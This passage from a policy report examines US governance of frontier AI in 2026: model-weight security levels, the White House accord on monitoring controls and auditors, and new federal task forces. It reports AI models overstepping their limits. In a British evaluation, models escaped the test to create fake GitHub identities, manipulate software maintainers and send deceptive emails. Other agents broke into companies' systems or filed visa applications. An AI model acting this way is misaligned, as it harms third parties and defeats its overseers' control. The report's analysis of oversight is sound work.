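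Critics objected to the secrecy for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable rules, argued that rules to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies may read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants less regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The June order rules out a legal licensing requirement, but a company that depends on the government for contracts and permits may not feel free to launch while officials are still objecting.

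### A British evaluation with 19 real targets

In July 2026 the British institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers gave both models internet access and switched off important classifiers, the filters that normally detect and block dangerous cyber activity. This let them measure what the models could do if a thief or a skilled user removed the filters.

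The two models then went beyond the test environment and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They invented identities on GitHub (a website where programmers share code), tried to manipulate people who maintained real software, and sent deceptive emails. GitHub confirmed that this broke its terms of service.

The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents. A single bad decision may have led to a long series of emails. The totals therefore do not show that Mythos 5 is eight or nine times as likely as its rival to misbehave. A fair comparison would require knowing how many attempts each model made and in how many it left the test. The researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets.

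This was useful knowledge, and it came from an independent government team that had examined two competitors in the same way, which hardly anyone else can do. But the institute also caused some of the harm that testing should prevent, and afterwards it had to start building stricter network controls and live monitoring. Private testers have had similar trouble. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after Irregular, an outside testing firm, misconfigured an evaluation. If most developers hire the same few firms, one firm's mistake can affect several developers.

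### RAND's five security levels

RAND, a research institute that has long advised the American military, published the best-known scale for protecting model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff, breaking into buildings and exploiting unknown software flaws. They then defined five security levels by the attacks that each should usually withstand:

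| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
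| 5 | A leading state's top priority | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

Attackers at the higher levels also have tools and access their organisations built up earlier. A state may already have an agent at a supplier, for instance, and the budgets in the table exclude most of that agent's cost.

Some early steps are fairly ordinary. A company can keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and hire outside experts to try to steal them. The upper levels require changes to how a developer works, such as isolated networks, special hardware and physical limits on how much data can leave a building.

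A thief could copy 2 terabytes of model weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the hardware allowed only 1 megabit a second to leave the building, the theft would take about 185 days, which gives guards a reasonable chance of noticing. That slower connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words a second, which might be enough for a few thousand intelligence analysts but not for a popular chatbot. A developer with millions of customers needs faster connections in more places, so it is harder to protect.

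### What the state can supply

Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from the national security agencies. Those agencies can offer four kinds of help, which differ in how easily they extend to several companies:

| Help | What it does | Cost of adding another company |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Warns a company about methods or people that a foreign service is using | Low, apart from the risk of revealing a source |
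| Vetting | Looks for staff whom a foreign service could recruit or blackmail | Rises with the number of staff |
| Practice attacks | Finds weaknesses before a real spy does | High, because few people have the skills |
| Secure sites | Puts guards, fences and isolated networks around the machines | High for each site |

Strict vetting would also push out some researchers, perhaps to work for a rival abroad, because American security clearances normally require citizenship and many of the leading developers' researchers are foreign citizens. A single state-run project would have the same problem, since it would want to hire the same people.

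Some of the most expensive security work only needs to be done once. If designing secure hardware cost $4 billion, and installing and guarding it cost another $2 billion per developer, one project would pay $6 billion. Four developers would pay $12 billion in total, only twice as much. Technology companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure by 2026, so they could probably afford it.

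Lost speed is likely to be a bigger obstacle. Researchers on an isolated network cannot easily use outside software or work from home, and every experiment with the weights takes longer. A developer that accepted these limits alone would fall behind its competitors, so none has much reason to go first. The state could solve this by requiring the same security level of every leading developer at the same time. The June memorandum's security partnerships are voluntary, so they do not remove the competitive advantage of weaker security.

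### Is a single project the only secure one?

The leading developers have so far aimed for about the middle of RAND's scale. In May 2025, Anthropic added security measures designed to stop criminals and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated state operations. Google's safety framework recommends a minimum of about level 4 across the whole field for models that could fully automate AI research, but this does not show that Google has reached that level. There seems to be no public evidence that any developer has reached level 5.

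Government projects have a poor record against the same kind of attacker. The Manhattan Project had guarded sites, vetted staff and strict secrecy, yet the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had taken from the NSA, the agency that would help guard AI developers.

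Private contractors have sometimes done better. Lockheed and Northrop competed to develop stealth aircraft in the 1970s and 1980s and kept the most important details secret for years. But hackers whom American officials linked to China stole data on the F-35 fighter from contractors. These firms worked mainly for the government and had no consumer product used daily by millions of people, so an AI developer may find their successes hard to repeat.

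The claim that only a single project can be secure is therefore poorly supported. Level 5 security would probably need the state's skills and some form of compulsion, but it would not need a merger. A single project might still reach that level sooner, because officials would not have to negotiate with several boards, and thieves would have no weaker developer to target. These could be good reasons to secure one site first if AGI were only months away, but they are less persuasive if officials have two or three years to raise every developer to the same standard.

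### The White House accord

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord applies to existing models despite its title, because Trump had recently begun calling AI "super intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both run AI systems for the Pentagon.

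The companies accepted four commitments, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also describes:

1. They will set up controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The aim is that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) quotes the text.
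2. They will give the staff who oversee those controls enough authority to do so.
3. An independent external auditor will assess whether the controls work.
4. A committee of each company's board will review the reports of the internal and external auditors.

This closely resembles how American law treats company accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress required executives of listed companies to vouch for their financial controls and independent directors to oversee the outside auditor. In 2000, Enron's auditor had earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company, which gave it little reason to challenge Enron. Congress therefore limited the other work auditors could do for companies they audit and created a public board to inspect the auditors.

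The accord includes the controls, the auditor and the committee, but nobody inspects the auditors. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a model will behave as intended, whereas accountants have detailed standards for checking a balance sheet. Each company can choose a friendly auditor and agree on a narrow test with it. The auditor then reports to the company's board, and the four commitments do not include disclosing its findings to the public or Congress.

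The White House announced no penalties for breaking the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". In 2023 seven leading companies had also voluntarily promised President Biden that they would test their systems inside and outside the company before release, as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records. Biden then issued the executive order on reporting that Trump later revoked. According to the new accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg also described the accord as a start.

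### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously led the Securities and Exchange Commission. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The White House has not disclosed the group's budget.

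The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for answering questions about how the government should handle AI. The force's recommendations are therefore due around 12 February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers to study risks in three areas: cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use research, and the control of models and accountability for them.

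The force had already told AI companies to report and immediately correct any behaviour like that of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website while the company was testing them between May and August. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

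The force does not appear to have any legal power of its own to punish a company that fails to report, but its members have some through their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against deceptive business practices, and might treat a company's broken public promise as one. The Pentagon can stop buying from the company. Companies may therefore take an instruction from the force more seriously than its legal status suggests.

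### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force of its own on 5 November, based on a memorandum of 13 October. It has two chairs, the associate attorney general and an associate deputy attorney general, and includes representatives of the FBI and the National Security Division. According to the National Law Review, it has six functions:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI
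- prevent different offices from pursuing conflicting cases
- recommend priorities for enforcement
- act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group
- take in the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits
- write guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance, and advise on new laws that avoid "burdensome regulation".

Under the memorandum, federal prosecutors should notify the task force, when it asks, as they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle a case. They do not appear to need the task force's approval. The National Law Review still expects the extra step to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place in Washington to make their case. Notification could prevent two prosecutors from making inconsistent demands of a developer. It could also alert political appointees early to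 a case against a company the president likes, or let them encourage a case against a company he dislikes.

Prosecutors may have difficulty with incidents like those of 2026 because the main federal hacking law applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and a developer whose agent does so unexpectedly may not have intended it. Private lawsuits could settle some questions about responsibility sooner. Duball notes that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that helped The Intercept obtain the Pentagon contracts, has brought a class action against OpenAI in California over its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

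### Deadlines for the six companies

Officials met representatives of the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. The White House's statement, as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), contains these:

| Deadline | Step | How firm is the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The companies "agreed" |
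| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for setting up internal controls | The companies agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | The companies "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "will aim to" |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines make a difference, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. The content of each company's standards is much harder to check. A company could meet the January deadline with standards so low that its models already satisfied them, and the White House statement, as CNA reports it, sets no common minimum.

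The companies also had only four weeks to hire an auditor. Few organisations can test frontier models, and most of them already work for the developers. Several companies may well choose the same auditor, which would make their results easier to compare but leave them all relying on one organisation's judgement.

### Self-policing and central influence

The accord relies on self-regulation, as its critics say, and Trump has said approvingly that the companies "have to self-police". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. The voluntary approach has given the government some information it would otherwise lack, and the companies could start without waiting for Congress. But it works least well when a developer has found a serious problem just before an important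 launch, which is also when it matters most.

Clayton answers that the government will be the "cop on the beat". In an interview described in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its maker: "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said the task force was considering compulsory incident reports, and he wanted candid talks that would keep the government informed without "holding people back". But his group mainly has a list of promises to enforce rather than a law. Compulsory reporting would help close that gap, particularly if Congress wrote it into law with a penalty large enough to matter to a big company.

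Another criticism is that the force gives the White House too much influence over all the developers. It brings intelligence, military procurement and consumer protection into one small group that answers to the president and his chief of staff. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon could once hope for fairer treatment from other agencies, as Anthropic found when the NSA kept using its models. That is less likely if the same few people coordinate every agency's position. Michael's membership is an obvious concern because he wrote the assessment that justified excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work and now helps oversee the whole industry.

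Having several developers offers little protection if they all accept the same White House requests or the same contract terms. Huang said approvingly after the signing that the developers were "moving together as one". Smaller developers are not involved, and they may later have to meet standards that their largest competitors helped to write.

The force's defenders can fairly argue that somebody needed to coordinate. Agencies had improvised their handling of Fable 5, and several officials were reviewing new models. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The instruction to report such behaviour came in October, five months after the visa applications began. A single office receiving every report could notice if different companies' models were failing in the same way.

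Coordination could be public and run from outside the White House. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency would still be part of the executive branch, and the president might be able to dismiss its head. But Congress could set its powers and budget, require it to publish its rules, and have it send auditors' findings to legislators of both parties. Some test results would have to remain secret because attackers could learn from them what to try. The definition of a covered model and the minimum standards for auditors seem much safer to publish.
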